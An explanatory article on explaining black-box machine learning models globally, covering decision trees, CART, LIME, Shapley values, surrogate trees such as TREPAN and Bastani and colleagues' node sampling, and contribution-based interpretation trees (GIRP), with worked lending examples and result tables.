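# Explaining Black-Box Models as a Whole with Surrogate Trees and Interpretation Trees

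## Black-box models, decision trees and global explanation

Surrogate trees and interpretation trees are small diagrams of yes-or-no questions used to understand a machine learning model that people cannot read directly. A surrogate tree imitates the model's predictions. An interpretation tree, introduced in 2018, shows which inputs mattered most to those predictions and under what conditions, but is not used to make predictions itself. Both are meant to explain the model's overall behaviour rather than a single prediction. They build on two older ideas, the decision tree and the practice of dividing a prediction into contributions from each input.

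### Models and black boxes

A machine learning model is a rule that turns inputs into an output. The input variables are called features. For a loan applicant, they might be income, existing debt and the number of missed payments. The rule also contains numbers called parameters, which training adjusts until the outputs fit a collection of past cases. The result is a trained model, whose parameters normally stay fixed while people use it. A model can have far more parameters than features, so one with three features might have three million parameters.

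A neural network is a model that passes its inputs through layers of simple units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the numbers it receives and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the result. The weights are the model's parameters, and the largest networks have many billions of them.

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) distinguishes two senses of "black box". A model may be a black box because its owner keeps it secret, as with COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Or it may be open to inspection but too complicated for anyone to understand. Deep neural networks (those with many layers) are usually black boxes in this second sense, because an engineer can read every weight and still not understand the model. Someone outside a secret model can at best submit inputs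 and record outputs. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) calls this "black-box" access and contrasts it with full access to a model's structure. A surrogate tree needs only inputs and outputs, so it can be used in either case.

### Decision trees

A decision tree is a model made of questions about features. Here is an invented one that a lender might use:

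```
Missed a payment in the past year?
├─ no:  LOW RISK
└─ yes: Debt above 40% of yearly income?
        ├─ yes: HIGH RISK
        └─ no:  More than two years in current job?
                ├─ yes: LOW RISK
                └─ no:  HIGH RISK
```

Each question is a split, the question at the top is the root, and each final answer is a leaf. This tree has three splits, four leaves and a depth of three, meaning that its longest path has three questions. Any path from root to leaf can be read as an if-then rule. For example, if an applicant has missed a payment in the past year, owes no more than 40% of a year's income and has held the current job for more than two years, then the risk is low. Every applicant ends in exactly one leaf, so the four rules cover all possible applicants and never contradict one another, which is much of the appeal of using a tree to describe a whole model.

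A decision tree built from real data can be small. In the late 1970s, researchers at the University of California, San Diego Medical Center recorded 19 variables for each of 215 heart attack patients. From these records, the statistician Leo Breiman and three colleagues built a test of three questions, about blood pressure, age and a fast heart rhythm called sinus tachycardia. According to the American Mathematical Society's *How to Grow and Prune a Classification Tree*, it was more accurate than any other known test for identifying patients likely to die within 30 days. TIBCO's *Characteristics of Classification Trees* describes one path through the tree, which predicts death within 30 days for patients whose lowest systolic pressure in the first 24 hours is above 91, who are older than 62.5 and who have sinus tachycardia.

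### How CART grows a tree

Breiman and his colleagues published their method in 1984 under the name Classification and Regression Trees, or CART. The algorithm starts with all the training cases in one group and looks for the question that best separates the classes. To compare questions it needs a measure of how mixed a group is, and the usual choice is Gini impurity:

$$i = 1 - \sum_j p_j^2$$

where $p_j$ is the share of the group's cases that belong to class $j$. Gini impurity is the chance that two cases drawn at random from the group (putting the first back before drawing again) belong to different classes. A group with only one class scores 0. With two classes the maximum is 0.5, at an even mix.

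Suppose a lender has records of 1,000 borrowers, of whom 300 turned out to be high risk. The impurity is $1 - 0.3^2 - 0.7^2 = 0.42$. The lender then splits the borrowers by whether they had missed a payment. Of the 500 who had, 270 are high risk, and of the 500 who had not, 30 are. The group with missed payments has impurity $1 - 0.54^2 - 0.46^2 \approx 0.497$, and the group without has $1 - 0.06^2 - 0.94^2 \approx 0.113$. The groups are the same size, so the average is about 0.305, and the split lowers the impurity by about 0.115.

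CART makes this calculation for every feature and every threshold that would divide the cases differently. For the heart attack data, that means at most 215 × 19 = 4,085 candidate questions at the root. The algorithm keeps the question with the largest drop and then repeats the search in each of the two new groups.

Measuring impurity can reveal the value of a split that barely reduces the number of mistakes. In the lending example, labelling everyone low risk misclassifies 300 borrowers. After the split, the best labels still misclassify 260, although one of the two groups is now nearly pure. The American Mathematical Society article repeats a clearer example from Breiman and his colleagues, in which two rival splits both misclassify 25% of the cases but only one produces a completely pure group. That split has lower impurity, and choosing it often leads to a better tree further down.

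The procedure is greedy, meaning it picks the best question available at each step and never revises an earlier one. Vidal and Ferry therefore classify greedy tree-growing as a heuristic, and the resulting tree may not be the best tree of its size.

Greed also complicates the decision of when to stop. A split that achieves little can open the way to one that achieves a lot, so CART does not stop at the first weak split. It keeps going until every leaf is pure and then cuts branches back, because a tree that fits every oddity of its training cases tends to do worse on new ones. This pruning minimises

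$$R_\alpha(T) = R(T) + \alpha \times (\text{number of leaves of } T)$$

where $R(T)$ is the tree's error rate and $\alpha$ is a price per leaf. At $\alpha = 0.01$, an extra leaf has to remove at least one percentage point of error to earn its place. To set the price, the analyst usually divides the data into about ten parts, grows trees on nine of them, measures the error on the tenth, and rotates. Trees can also predict numbers instead of classes. Each leaf then gives the average outcome of its cases, and the variance of the outcomes takes the place of Gini impurity.

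### Forests, and what a person can step through

A random forest is an ensemble, a model that combines the outputs of many other models. Here those models are decision trees, which differ because each one grows with some randomness in the cases or features available to it. For a new case, the forest predicts the class that most of its trees predict.

*Random Forests* (Breiman, 2001) shows why people give up a readable tree diagram for the accuracy of a forest. On a data set of letters in 26 classes, a forest of 100 trees had a test error of 3.5%, while its individual trees averaged 19.8%. A carefully pruned single tree would probably do better than 19.8%, because the forest's trees are deliberately randomised. Each tree in the forest is a set of if-then rules, but a hundred of them together are, in Breiman's word, "impenetrable" to simple interpretation.

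A model with readable parts is not necessarily readable as a whole. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) proposed a stricter test called simulatability, which requires that a person can take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation behind the prediction in reasonable time. A short tree passes this test, but a tree with thousands of leaves or a linear model with thousands of weights does not. Lipton therefore denied that trees and linear models are inherently readable, since a compact neural network could be more transparent than a large model of either kind. He also noted that simulatability is ambiguous for trees in particular, because a person may need only ten steps to follow one case down a tree that is too large to understand in full. When a tree is used to explain a model as a whole, what matters is whether a person can understand the full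 tree.

The test remains in use. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a comparison of readable models, capped the depth of its decision trees to keep them simulatable. Limits on how large a model can be before a person fails the test are commonly based on the small number of items people can hold in mind at once.

### Local and global explanation

A local explanation says why a model gave one particular output, such as why it rejected a certain applicant. A global explanation describes how the model behaves over all the inputs of interest. A good local explanation may not describe the model well for other inputs. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) point out in *Why Should I Trust You?* that a feature can matter a great deal overall but not at all near one case, or the reverse. For image models, a local explanation can fail to hold even for nearly identical inputs. Lipton warns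 in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that changing a single pixel may produce a very different map of which pixels matter.

Linear models are the exception, and they are the easiest place to see what a contribution is. A contribution is the share of one prediction that an explanation method assigns to one feature. Take a risk score equal to 5, plus 10 for each missed payment, plus 0.5 for each percentage point of debt relative to income. If the average applicant has missed one payment and has debt of 30%, the average score is 30. An applicant with three missed payments and debt of 20% scores 45. The gap of 15 divides cleanly:

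- missed payments: $10 \times (3 - 1) = +20$
- debt: $0.5 \times (20 - 30) = -5$

For a linear model whose features vary independently, Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, give the contribution of feature $j$ as $w_j(x_j - \bar{x}_j)$, its weight times its distance from the average. The contributions change from one applicant to the next but the weights do not, so two weights and a constant describe the model everywhere. A forest or a neural network has no fixed weight for each feature. The effect of one more missed payment may depend on debt, income and how many payments the applicant has already missed.

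### LIME

LIME, the method that Ribeiro and colleagues introduced, avoids this problem by fitting a small linear model to the black box in the neighbourhood of one case. To explain the black box's output for a document, LIME makes thousands of copies with random words deleted and records the output for each. It then fits a linear model to those outputs, counting errors more heavily on copies closer to the original, and gives nonzero weights to only a few words, perhaps ten. These words and their weights are the explanation.

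In one of their examples, a classifier sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on posts it had not seen. LIME's explanation of one prediction gave weight to words like "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training documents, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. A classifier trained on the same collection had 57.3% accuracy on ordinary web pages about the two subjects.

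A weakness of the method is its reliance on a neighbourhood. The user has to decide how quickly a copy's weight falls with its distance from the case. If the black box is strongly nonlinear even close to the case, no small linear model will fit it well there.

### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, describes the value of a game to a player as the player's expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random. If players join the group one at a time, this value is the amount the group's winnings rise when a given player joins, averaged over all possible orders. In machine learning, the features are the players, and Shapley values divide the gap between one prediction and the average prediction among them.

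Write $F$ for the set of all features, and $v(S)$ for the model's average output when the features in $S$ have this applicant's values and the rest vary. The contribution of feature $i$ is then

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The bracketed term is the change in the output when feature $i$ joins the features in $S$. The fraction in front is the proportion of orderings of the features in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$.

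With two features there are only two orders. Suppose the average score is 30. Fixing only missed payments at the applicant's value raises it to 50, fixing only debt raises it to 40, and fixing both gives the actual score of 80. Fixing missed payments first therefore adds 20, and then fixing debt adds 30. In the other order, debt adds 10 and missed payments add 40. Averaging the two orders gives missed payments a contribution of 30 and debt a contribution of 20, which sum to the 50-point gap between the average and actual scores. Heavy debt and missed payments together raise this score by 20 points more than the sum of their separate effects, and the method splits those 20 points equally between them.

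Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods that explain a prediction as a sum of contributions, only Shapley values meet three conditions. The contributions add up to the prediction, an absent feature contributes nothing, and a feature's contribution never falls when the model changes so that the feature matters at least as much in every combination. They also found a weighting for the altered copies in LIME that makes its linear fit return Shapley values.

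The guarantee requires a lot of computation. With 19 features there are 524,288 subsets, so in practice software samples them. The guarantee also does not specify how to let the remaining features "vary". A common shortcut fills them in from other cases in the data, as if features were independent, and so may run the model on a 20-year-old with thirty years in the same job. The resulting contributions then depend partly on the model's predictions for applicants who could not exist.

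### Three routes to the whole model

One way to explain an entire model without looking inside it is to train a readable model to imitate its answers. Another is to collect local explanations for many cases and look for patterns in them. Ribeiro and colleagues did this by putting LIME's weights into a table, with a row for each case, and picking a few cases that together covered the most influential features. A third option, which Rudin recommends when the stakes are high, is to train a readable model from the start instead of a black box.

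## Surrogate trees trained on a model's answers

A surrogate tree is a decision tree whose training labels are another model's outputs. An ordinary tree learns from pairs $(x_i, y_i)$, where $x_i$ holds the features of one case and $y_i$ is the true outcome, such as whether a borrower repaid. A surrogate tree learns from pairs $(x_i, f(x_i))$, where $f$ is the black box. If the black box rates a borrower as high risk and the borrower later repays in full, the correct label for the surrogate tree is still "high risk", because the tree is meant to predict the black box's output rather than the borrower's behavior.

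The basic measure of success is fidelity. For a tree $T$ that sorts $n$ test inputs into classes, it is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[T(x_i) = f(x_i)]$$

which is the share of inputs on which the tree and the black box give the same answer. When the outputs are numbers, people usually report the average squared difference between the two instead.

### The plain recipe

The simplest way to build a surrogate tree is to run the black box on a set of inputs, such as its own training cases, and fit an ordinary decision tree of limited size to its outputs. Measuring fidelity requires cases held out from fitting the tree, because a large enough tree can memorise the labels it has seen.

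State, Ruggieri and Turini (2026) followed this procedure in *REASONX* on five credit and income datasets. Their black boxes were ensembles built with XGBoost, a widely used program in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. They trained each ensemble on 70% of the cases, then split the remaining 30%, using 70% of it to grow a surrogate tree and the rest to test that tree. On the Adult Income data, which labels 48,842 people by whether they earn more than $50,000 a year, a surrogate tree of depth three agreed with the ensemble on 92.1% of the test cases.

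Ready-made software does much the same. R Documentation's *Decision tree surrogate model* covers a tool called TreeSurrogate in the iml package, which fits a conditional inference tree to a model's predictions. At each node, a tree of this kind tests every feature for a statistical association with the predictions, splits on the feature with the smallest p-value, and stops when no association is significant. TreeSurrogate also stops at a depth of two unless the user raises the limit. A tree that shallow has at most four leaves, so it can give at most four different answers however varied the model's outputs are. The tool reports the loss as

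$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{variance of the differences between tree and model}}{\text{variance of the model's predictions}}$$

### Where the data run out

Raising the limit creates a different problem. Each split divides the cases, so the program has fewer of them from which to choose the lower splits. Researchers have tested surrogate trees on a data set with 404 training patients and 384 features. After four levels of even splits, each node holds about 25 patients, and the program must use those 25 to choose among the 384 features. Some feature will separate the labels well by chance, so the lower part of the tree will describe accidents of the sample instead of the model.

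When a tree that predicts real outcomes has too few cases at a node, its builder has to find more patients. The builder of a surrogate tree can invent them, because the labels come from the black box. The builder makes up a patient's features, submits them to the model, and records the answer. Each new label takes only the computing time for one prediction, and the builder can add cases wherever the tree has too few. The main question is how to invent enough inputs for the deep nodes while keeping them reasonably like real ones.

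### TREPAN

Craven and Shavlik presented an algorithm called TREPAN in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (1995). In a survey of methods that combine trees with neural networks, Li, Song and colleagues (2022) credit them with the first algorithm to extract a decision tree from a network while treating the network as a black box.

TREPAN uses the network as an oracle, a source that can label any input, and treats the network's output as the correct label. It first uses the network to relabel all the original training cases. It then grows the tree node by node, adding artificial cases to the real ones at each node until there are at least 1,000, the minimum Craven and Shavlik set.

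Every case TREPAN invents for a node must satisfy the splits on the path from the root to that node. In a lender's tree, a node might hold applicants who have missed a payment and whose debt is at most 40% of income. TREPAN would set "missed a payment" to yes, draw a debt level from the part of the observed range at or below 40%, and draw income, age and the other features from their observed distributions. The network then labels each invented case, and these additions give a node five splits below the root as many cases as the root has.

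TREPAN draws each feature separately, as the common shortcut for Shapley values does, so it can produce a 20-year-old with thirty years in the same job. Some of the tree's splits may then go toward matching the network's answers about such cases.

Most tree programs of the time finished one branch before starting on the next. TREPAN instead expands the node where another split could do the most for fidelity. It scores each node $n$ by

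$$\text{reach}(n) \times (1 - \text{fidelity}(n))$$

where reach is the estimated share of all inputs that arrive at the node and fidelity is the tree's agreement with the network on those inputs. Suppose 40% of inputs reach one node and the tree already agrees with the network on 95% of them. The score is $0.4 \times 0.05 = 0.02$. A second node that only 10% of inputs reach, with 70% agreement, scores $0.1 \times 0.3 = 0.03$ and goes first. The score is also the share of all inputs on which the tree currently errs at that node, so someone who stops TREPAN early still has a tree that has dealt with many of the largest disagreements.

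TREPAN also uses an unusual kind of split, the m-of-n split, which lists $n$ conditions and sends a case down the "yes" branch if at least $m$ of them hold. A lender's tree could test whether at least two of these are true: the applicant has missed a payment, debt exceeds 40% of income, and the current job began less than two years ago. A tree with ordinary splits needs five of them to express the same rule, because it has to test debt and employment on both branches of the missed-payment split.

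To find such a split, TREPAN starts with the single condition that has the best gain ratio, an entropy-based relative of the Gini criterion. It then tries adding one condition at a time, either keeping the threshold $m$ the same or raising it by one, so that "2 of {a, b}" can become "2 of {a, b, c}" or "3 of {a, b, c}". It keeps changes that improve the gain ratio. A feature may not appear in two either-or splits on the same path, because constructing a case that satisfies both could be a hard logical problem.

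A node becomes a leaf once the queries make it nearly certain that the network gives the same label to almost all cases that reach it. In Craven and Shavlik's experiments, the probability that the most common label covered at least 95% of the node's cases had to exceed 95%. They also limited each tree to 15 splits, the number in a full tree of depth four.

Craven and Shavlik tested the method on four tasks: diagnosing heart disease, identifying the party of members of Congress from their votes, recognising promoters in DNA (stretches that start the reading of a gene), and recognising DNA regions that code for proteins. They compared TREPAN with C4.5, a standard program that, like CART, learns from the true outcomes.

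| Problem | Cases | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | Splits, C4.5 | Splits, TREPAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 303 | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 17.5 | 11.8 |
| Promoters | 468 | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 11.2 | 9.2 |
| Protein coding | 20,000 | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 155.0 | 10.0 |
| Voting | 435 | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 20.1 | 11.2 |

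TREPAN's trees predicted the true outcomes better than C4.5's on all four problems, although they were trained only on the network's labels. The difference was statistically significant on every problem except promoters. A network that has smoothed over the noise in data from 303 patients can apparently provide better training labels than the original data, especially when it can label as many extra cases as TREPAN needs.

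The promoter tree, however, matched the true labels on 87.6% of the test cases and its own network on only 85.7%. It was a respectable classifier, but someone reading it to learn about the network would have been misled in about one case in seven.

TREPAN's trees had fewer splits than C4.5's, partly because of the cap. An m-of-n split takes longer to read than an ordinary one, so Craven and Shavlik also counted symbols, scoring such a split as $n$. By that measure, TREPAN's tree was slightly larger than C4.5's on the heart disease data (20.8 against 17.5) and about twice as large on the promoter data (23.8 against 11.2). It was much smaller only on the protein data (36 against 155).

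The networks in these experiments were small. Each had at most one hidden layer, with no more than 40 units, and some may have had none, since that was an option. Li and colleagues add that the original algorithm handled only classification and that m-of-n splits are awkward when there are many features. Several later researchers kept TREPAN's use of queries but returned to ordinary splits. One group combined TREPAN's sampling with a CART tree, and another generated the extra cases with a genetic algorithm and then filtered out the outliers.

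### Born-again trees

In 1996, Breiman and Shang proposed a different way to invent cases for what they called born-again trees, single trees meant to be nearly as accurate as an ensemble. As Jiang (2022) describes it in *A Comparison of Single Tree Models*, the procedure picks a real case at random and then, with a probability of one half, replaces the value of a randomly chosen feature with a value from another case. The ensemble labels the altered case, and the process repeats until there are enough cases. The combinations are more plausible than TREPAN's because most of each invented case comes from one real case.

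Jiang tested the idea on six data sets of 167 to 1,030 cases, using a newer kind of ensemble as the teacher and ten invented cases for every original one. The born-again trees predicted true outcomes more accurately than CART's trees on all six data sets at a depth of three, and on five of them at depths of four and five. They also tended to have more leaves under the same depth limit, and were still far less accurate than the ensemble.

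Born-again trees only partly solve the shortage of cases at deep nodes. The builder generates cases across the whole input space and passes them down the tree, so only a few reach any one deep node. If one case in a thousand reaches a node, collecting a thousand cases there requires generating about a million.

### Sampling inside each node

Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, found a way to draw cases directly inside a node without treating the features as unrelated. They begin by fitting a mixture of Gaussians to the training inputs:

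$$p(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{K} \phi_j \prod_{i=1}^{d} \mathcal{N}(x_i;\, \mu_{ji}, \sigma_{ji})$$

A Gaussian mixture model describes the inputs as $K$ overlapping clusters. Cluster $j$ contains a share $\phi_j$ of all cases, and within it each of the $d$ features follows its own normal distribution with mean $\mu_{ji}$ and standard deviation $\sigma_{ji}$. Features are independent within a cluster but not across the whole population. For example, one cluster can hold young people with short careers and another can hold older people with long ones, which makes a 20-year-old with thirty years of service unlikely.

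The splits above a node confine each feature to a range, $s_i \le x_i \le t_i$, where either end may be infinite. The node is therefore a box, and a mixture of Gaussians restricted to a box is still a mixture. Each bell curve loses the parts outside the box, and the clusters get new weights in proportion to how much of each lies inside:

$$\tilde{\phi}_j \propto \phi_j \; q_{j1} \, q_{j2} \cdots q_{jd}$$

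Here $q_{ji}$ is the share of cluster $j$'s bell curve for feature $i$ that lies between $s_i$ and $t_i$. For example, suppose two clusters have equal weight and average ages of 40 and 60, both with a standard deviation of 10. A node for people over 50 contains about 16% of the first cluster and 84% of the second, so the weights change from 0.5 each to about 0.16 and 0.84. To generate a case, the algorithm picks a cluster using the new weights. It then draws each feature from the part of that cluster's bell curve between $s_i$ and $t_i$, so every case belongs to the node, however deep the node is.

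The split rule is a version of CART's. For a set of conditions $C$, Bastani and colleagues define

$$H(f, C) = \Pr[C]\left(1 - \sum_y \Pr[f(x) = y \mid C]^2\right)$$

which is the Gini impurity of the black box's labels among inputs that satisfy $C$, multiplied by the probability that an input satisfies $C$. The gain from splitting a node $N$ on feature $i$ at threshold $t$ is

$$G(i,t) = H(f, C_N) - \bigl[H(f, C_{\text{left}}) + H(f, C_{\text{right}})\bigr]$$

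where $C_N$ stands for the conditions on the path to $N$, $C_{\text{left}}$ adds the condition $x_i \le t$ to them, and $C_{\text{right}}$ adds $x_i > t$ instead. The algorithm estimates these quantities from $n$ freshly drawn cases per node, 1,000 in the diabetes experiment described below. It always splits the leaf with the largest gain, and it stops when the tree reaches the chosen size or the best gain is zero. The factor $\Pr[C]$ has a role similar to that of reach in TREPAN, because it stops the algorithm from spending splits on corners that few inputs visit.

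### What the convergence theorem covers

With infinitely many draws, the algorithm would know every gain exactly. Bastani and colleagues call the tree it would then build the exact greedy tree, $T^*$. Their theorem concerns the tree $\hat{T}$ that the algorithm builds from finite samples. For any $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ above zero, there is a sample size $n$ at which, with probability at least $1 - \delta$,

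$$\Pr_{x \sim p}[\hat{T}(x) = T^*(x)] \ge 1 - \epsilon$$

With enough draws, the extracted tree almost certainly agrees with the exact greedy tree on almost all inputs. The proof assumes that the density $p$ is continuous and bounded and covers a bounded region, that no two splits tie for best, and that the trees are complete to a fixed depth. It shows that a sufficient number of draws $n$ exists but does not give its value.

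This guarantee removes the error due to random sampling, but it does not ensure that $T^*$ is close to the black box. Suppose a model answers "high risk" when exactly one of two unrelated yes-or-no features is "yes", and each feature is "yes" for half of all inputs. Splitting on either feature alone leaves both answers equally likely, so no first split has any gain. The algorithm stops with a single leaf that agrees with the model half the time, although a tree with three splits would copy it perfectly. An exact tie like this violates the theorem's assumptions, but a third feature with a slight effect of its own would break the tie, and a greedy algorithm would then waste its first split on that feature. CART is less likely to stop early because it grows the tree past weak splits and prunes it afterwards.

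$T^*$ will also disagree with the model on some inputs if matching the model's behaviour takes a thousand leaves and the reader allows 16. The theorem concerns agreement on inputs drawn from the fitted mixture, so it applies to real people only as far as the mixture resembles them.

### Fidelity against CART

How much the sampling helps therefore has to be tested by experiment. Bastani and colleagues compared their trees with the basic method, in which a CART tree learns from the black box's labels on the original training cases. For classification, they measured fidelity with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall into a number from 0 to 1. Here, precision is the share of the tree's positive answers that match the black box's, and recall is the share of the black box's positive answers that the tree also labels positive.

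| Data set | Cases | Black box | Fidelity with sampling | Fidelity of CART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 569 | random forest | 0.957 | 0.945 |
| Breast cancer | 569 | neural network | 0.956 | 0.949 |
| Dermatology | 366 | random forest | 0.970 | 0.967 |
| Dermatology | 366 | neural network | 0.997 | 0.964 |
| Prostate cancer | 97 | random forest | 0.900 | 0.818 |
| Prostate cancer | 97 | neural network | 0.842 | 0.820 |

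Sampling did better in every comparison, usually by a small margin. The largest gain, 0.082, was on the smallest data set, which fits the idea that the method mainly makes up for a shortage of cases. On four regression problems, the average squared difference between the tree's and the model's predictions was 8% to 38% lower than CART's.

A small gain in agreement can still make a large practical difference. *Interpretability via Model Extraction*, a workshop paper by the same authors (Bastani, Kim and Bastani, 2017), reports an example in which the black box was a controller that balances a pole on a moving cart by pushing the cart left or right. The controller earned the maximum score of 200. The paper's tree chose the same push as the controller in 86.8% of test situations, compared with 83.8% for CART's tree. When each tree controlled the cart, the paper's tree scored 190.0 and CART's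 scored 35.6. The additional three percentage points of agreement evidently included situations in which a wrong push drops the pole.

The paper's main example was a random forest, trained on 404 patients with 384 features, that predicts which patients are at high risk of type II diabetes. On this forest and on the cart controller, Bastani and colleagues' trees had higher fidelity than both CART and born-again trees at every tree size they tried. Their structure also varied less from run to run than that of born-again trees.

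But the forest itself predicted diabetes poorly, with an F1 score of 0.24 on the true outcomes. If its precision and recall were equal, about three out of four patients it flagged would not have had diabetes. Flagging every patient would have given an F1 score of 0.21, since only 11.8% had the disease. A surrogate tree can describe such a forest faithfully, which helps someone decide whether to trust the forest. But the tree's rules describe the forest, so readers should be cautious about taking them as facts about diabetes.

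### How people build surrogate trees now

Querying the model has not displaced the plain recipe. TreeSurrogate fits its tree to the data that the user supplies, and State and colleagues also used existing cases for their global surrogates. Their results show what an ordinary tree of depth three, with at most eight leaves, achieves against XGBoost in 2026:

| Data set | Cases | Share of the larger class | Fidelity at depth 3 |
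|---|---|---|---|
| Give Me Some Credit | 150,000 | 93% | 98.3% |
| Adult Income | 48,842 | 76% | 92.1% |
| Default of Credit Card Clients | 30,000 | 78% | 92.1% |
| Australian Credit Approval | 690 | 56% | 90.5% |
| South German Credit | 1,000 | 70% | 76.7% |

The top figure is less impressive than it looks because 93% of the borrowers in that data belong to one class, so a tree with no splits would probably agree with the model more than nine times in ten. The Australian result is more convincing because the classes are nearly balanced. The surrogate tree clearly failed on South German Credit. Having only about 210 training cases after the data was divided may have contributed, but the German model was probably also harder to imitate, since the Australian tree had even fewer cases, about 145.

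Deeper trees matched the model slightly better. On Adult Income, fidelity rose from 92.1% at depth three to 94.0% at depth four and 94.8% at depth five, but each extra level can double the number of leaves.

REASONX lets people query a tree after building it. The software turns each path into a set of linear constraints, and users can add their own. They can ask for the smallest change that would reverse a decision without lowering age or changing race or sex. They can also leave some of a person's features blank and ask which values would lead to which decision. The results come from the surrogate tree, so they carry over its errors in imitating the model. When State and colleagues asked for rules leading to the opposite decision, the tool returned them for 93% of the test cases on Adult Income and 77% on South German Credit, close to the fidelity of the two trees. It returned none when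 the tree and the ensemble disagreed on a case.

State and colleagues also used a surrogate to compare models. For one person whom both an ordinary tree and XGBoost placed in the high-income class, they compared the ordinary tree's rule with the rule from XGBoost's surrogate. Both rules used capital gains, but the ordinary tree's also used age and the surrogate's also used education. They took this as a difference between the two models, which assumes that the surrogate uses the same features as XGBoost. High fidelity alone does not ensure this. If two features are closely related, a surrogate can split on one while the model relies on the other, and their answers will still match nearly everywhere.

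In *Interpreting Random Forests*, Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues (2026) tested the assumption as part of the broadest comparison so far, applying 12 methods to random forests of 500 trees on 67 real data sets and in 11 simulations. They measured how closely each method matched the forest's predictions and, separately, how closely it matched the forest's choice of variables. Methods that did well on one measure often did poorly on the other. The method that best matched the forest's choice of variables picks the most typical tree from the forest. In two of the simulations, it matched the forest's predictions worst, and in one of those two the typical tree had 671 splits.

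The best method for matching the forest's predictions depended on the kind of output. Where the software allowed it, Mairhöfer and colleagues required each leaf to hold at least 10% of the training cases, which limits a tree to ten leaves. A standard regression tree of that size can output at most ten different numbers. SLIM instead fits a small additive model in each leaf, and it came closest to the forest on 23 of the 28 regression data sets. But the reader then has to understand a set of coefficients at every leaf, which a count of splits does not capture. On half of the regression data sets, a single linear equation ranked among the three closest imitations, so a tree was not always the natural summary.

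On the 39 classification data sets, inTrees had the best average rank. It extracts an ordered list of if-then rules from the forest's own trees. Conditional inference trees and CART trees trained on the forest's predictions ranked next. The CART surrogates did best on the largest data sets, as expected for a method that generates no additional cases. Mairhöfer and colleagues used mostly default settings and did not prune their CART trees, so careful tuning might improve the results of some lower-ranked methods.

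### Optimal trees and deeper networks

All the tree-growing methods so far are greedy because no known method can find an optimal decision tree in reasonable time for every large case. *Surrogate Graph Partitioning for Spatial Prediction* (2025) cites a 1976 proof that the problem is NP-complete. Faster computers and better algorithms have since made exact solutions practical for some problems. Exact solvers search over whole trees and can prove that no tree within the size limit makes fewer errors on the data.

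Vidal and Ferry point out that such a program can produce surrogates without modification. The user replaces the true labels with the black box's outputs, and the program finds the tree that best balances fidelity and size. The user can also impose requirements, for instance that the predicted risk never falls as debt rises. In the example where exactly one of two features must be "yes", an optimal solver allowed three splits would find the perfect tree that the greedy algorithm misses.

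An optimal tree is optimal only for the cases in the solver's data. When a region of the input space contains only 25 labelled patients, an optimal tree can fit chance patterns just as a greedy one can, so an exact solver still benefits from synthetic cases. For forests and other tree ensembles, an algorithm can avoid approximation by compiling the ensemble into a single tree with identical outputs.

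Neural networks have no such shortcut, and ordinary trees seem to approximate them less well as they get deeper. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) describes an experiment on five data sets in which researchers added hidden layers to a network one at a time and fitted surrogates around individual cases. The fidelity of ordinary decision trees levelled off or dropped once the network had two or three hidden layers. The paper's explanation is that each split cuts the input space straight across one feature, while a deep network's boundaries curve through many features at once, and a few straight cuts approximate a curve poorly. These were local surrogates, which usually have an easier task than global ones. In State and colleagues' experiments, trees fitted around single cases had higher fidelity than the global tree on four of the five data sets.

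As a remedy, the neural-tree experiment tested soft splits, which send a case near a threshold partly down both branches. Fidelity then fell much less as the networks grew. But a case in a soft tree no longer follows one path to one leaf, so the tree loses the if-then rules that made it worth reading.

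## Interpretation trees built from contributions

A surrogate tree can match almost all of a black box's predictions and still split on a feature that the black box does not use, because the tree learns only from those predictions. Yang, Rangarajan and Ranka (2018), in *Global Model Interpretation via Recursive Partitioning*, proposed growing a tree from feature contributions instead. Their algorithm, GIRP, starts from local explanations of many predictions, which give each feature's contribution to each prediction. It then grows an interpretation tree that splits on feature values, such as whether an applicant has missed a payment. GIRP favours splits where the feature's contribution differs greatly between the two sides.

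Suppose income and debt rise and fall together, and a lender's model uses only debt. GIRP scores a split on income by income's contributions, which are close to zero if the local explanations attribute the predictions to debt alone. How well this prevents misleading splits on income depends on the quality of those explanations, and Vidal and Ferry list sensitivity to correlated features among the known weaknesses of Shapley values.

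Yang and colleagues wanted to use the tree to understand how a model predicts, not to make predictions, so its leaves don't need to contain any. The reader looks at which features appear near the top, how strong their splits are, and under what conditions the lower splits apply.

### The contribution matrix

GIRP needs two tables, each with one row per sample and one column per feature. One holds the feature values. The other is the contribution matrix, in which $c_j^i$ is the contribution of feature $i$ to the prediction for sample $j$. Each row of this matrix is the local explanation of one prediction, and each column contains one feature's contributions across the whole data set, which a person would struggle to gather by reading explanations one at a time.

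For text, the contributions can come from LIME's linear fit to copies of a document with words deleted. Ribeiro and colleagues give an altered copy $z$ of document $x$ the weight

$$\exp\left(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2\right)$$

where $D$ is the distance between the copy and the original and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls. A procedure called the lasso, which pushes small coefficients to zero, selects a fixed number of words. Least squares then gives the coefficients of those words, which become the document's row in the matrix. Because LIME deletes words but never adds any, a word that is absent from a document contributes zero to its row.

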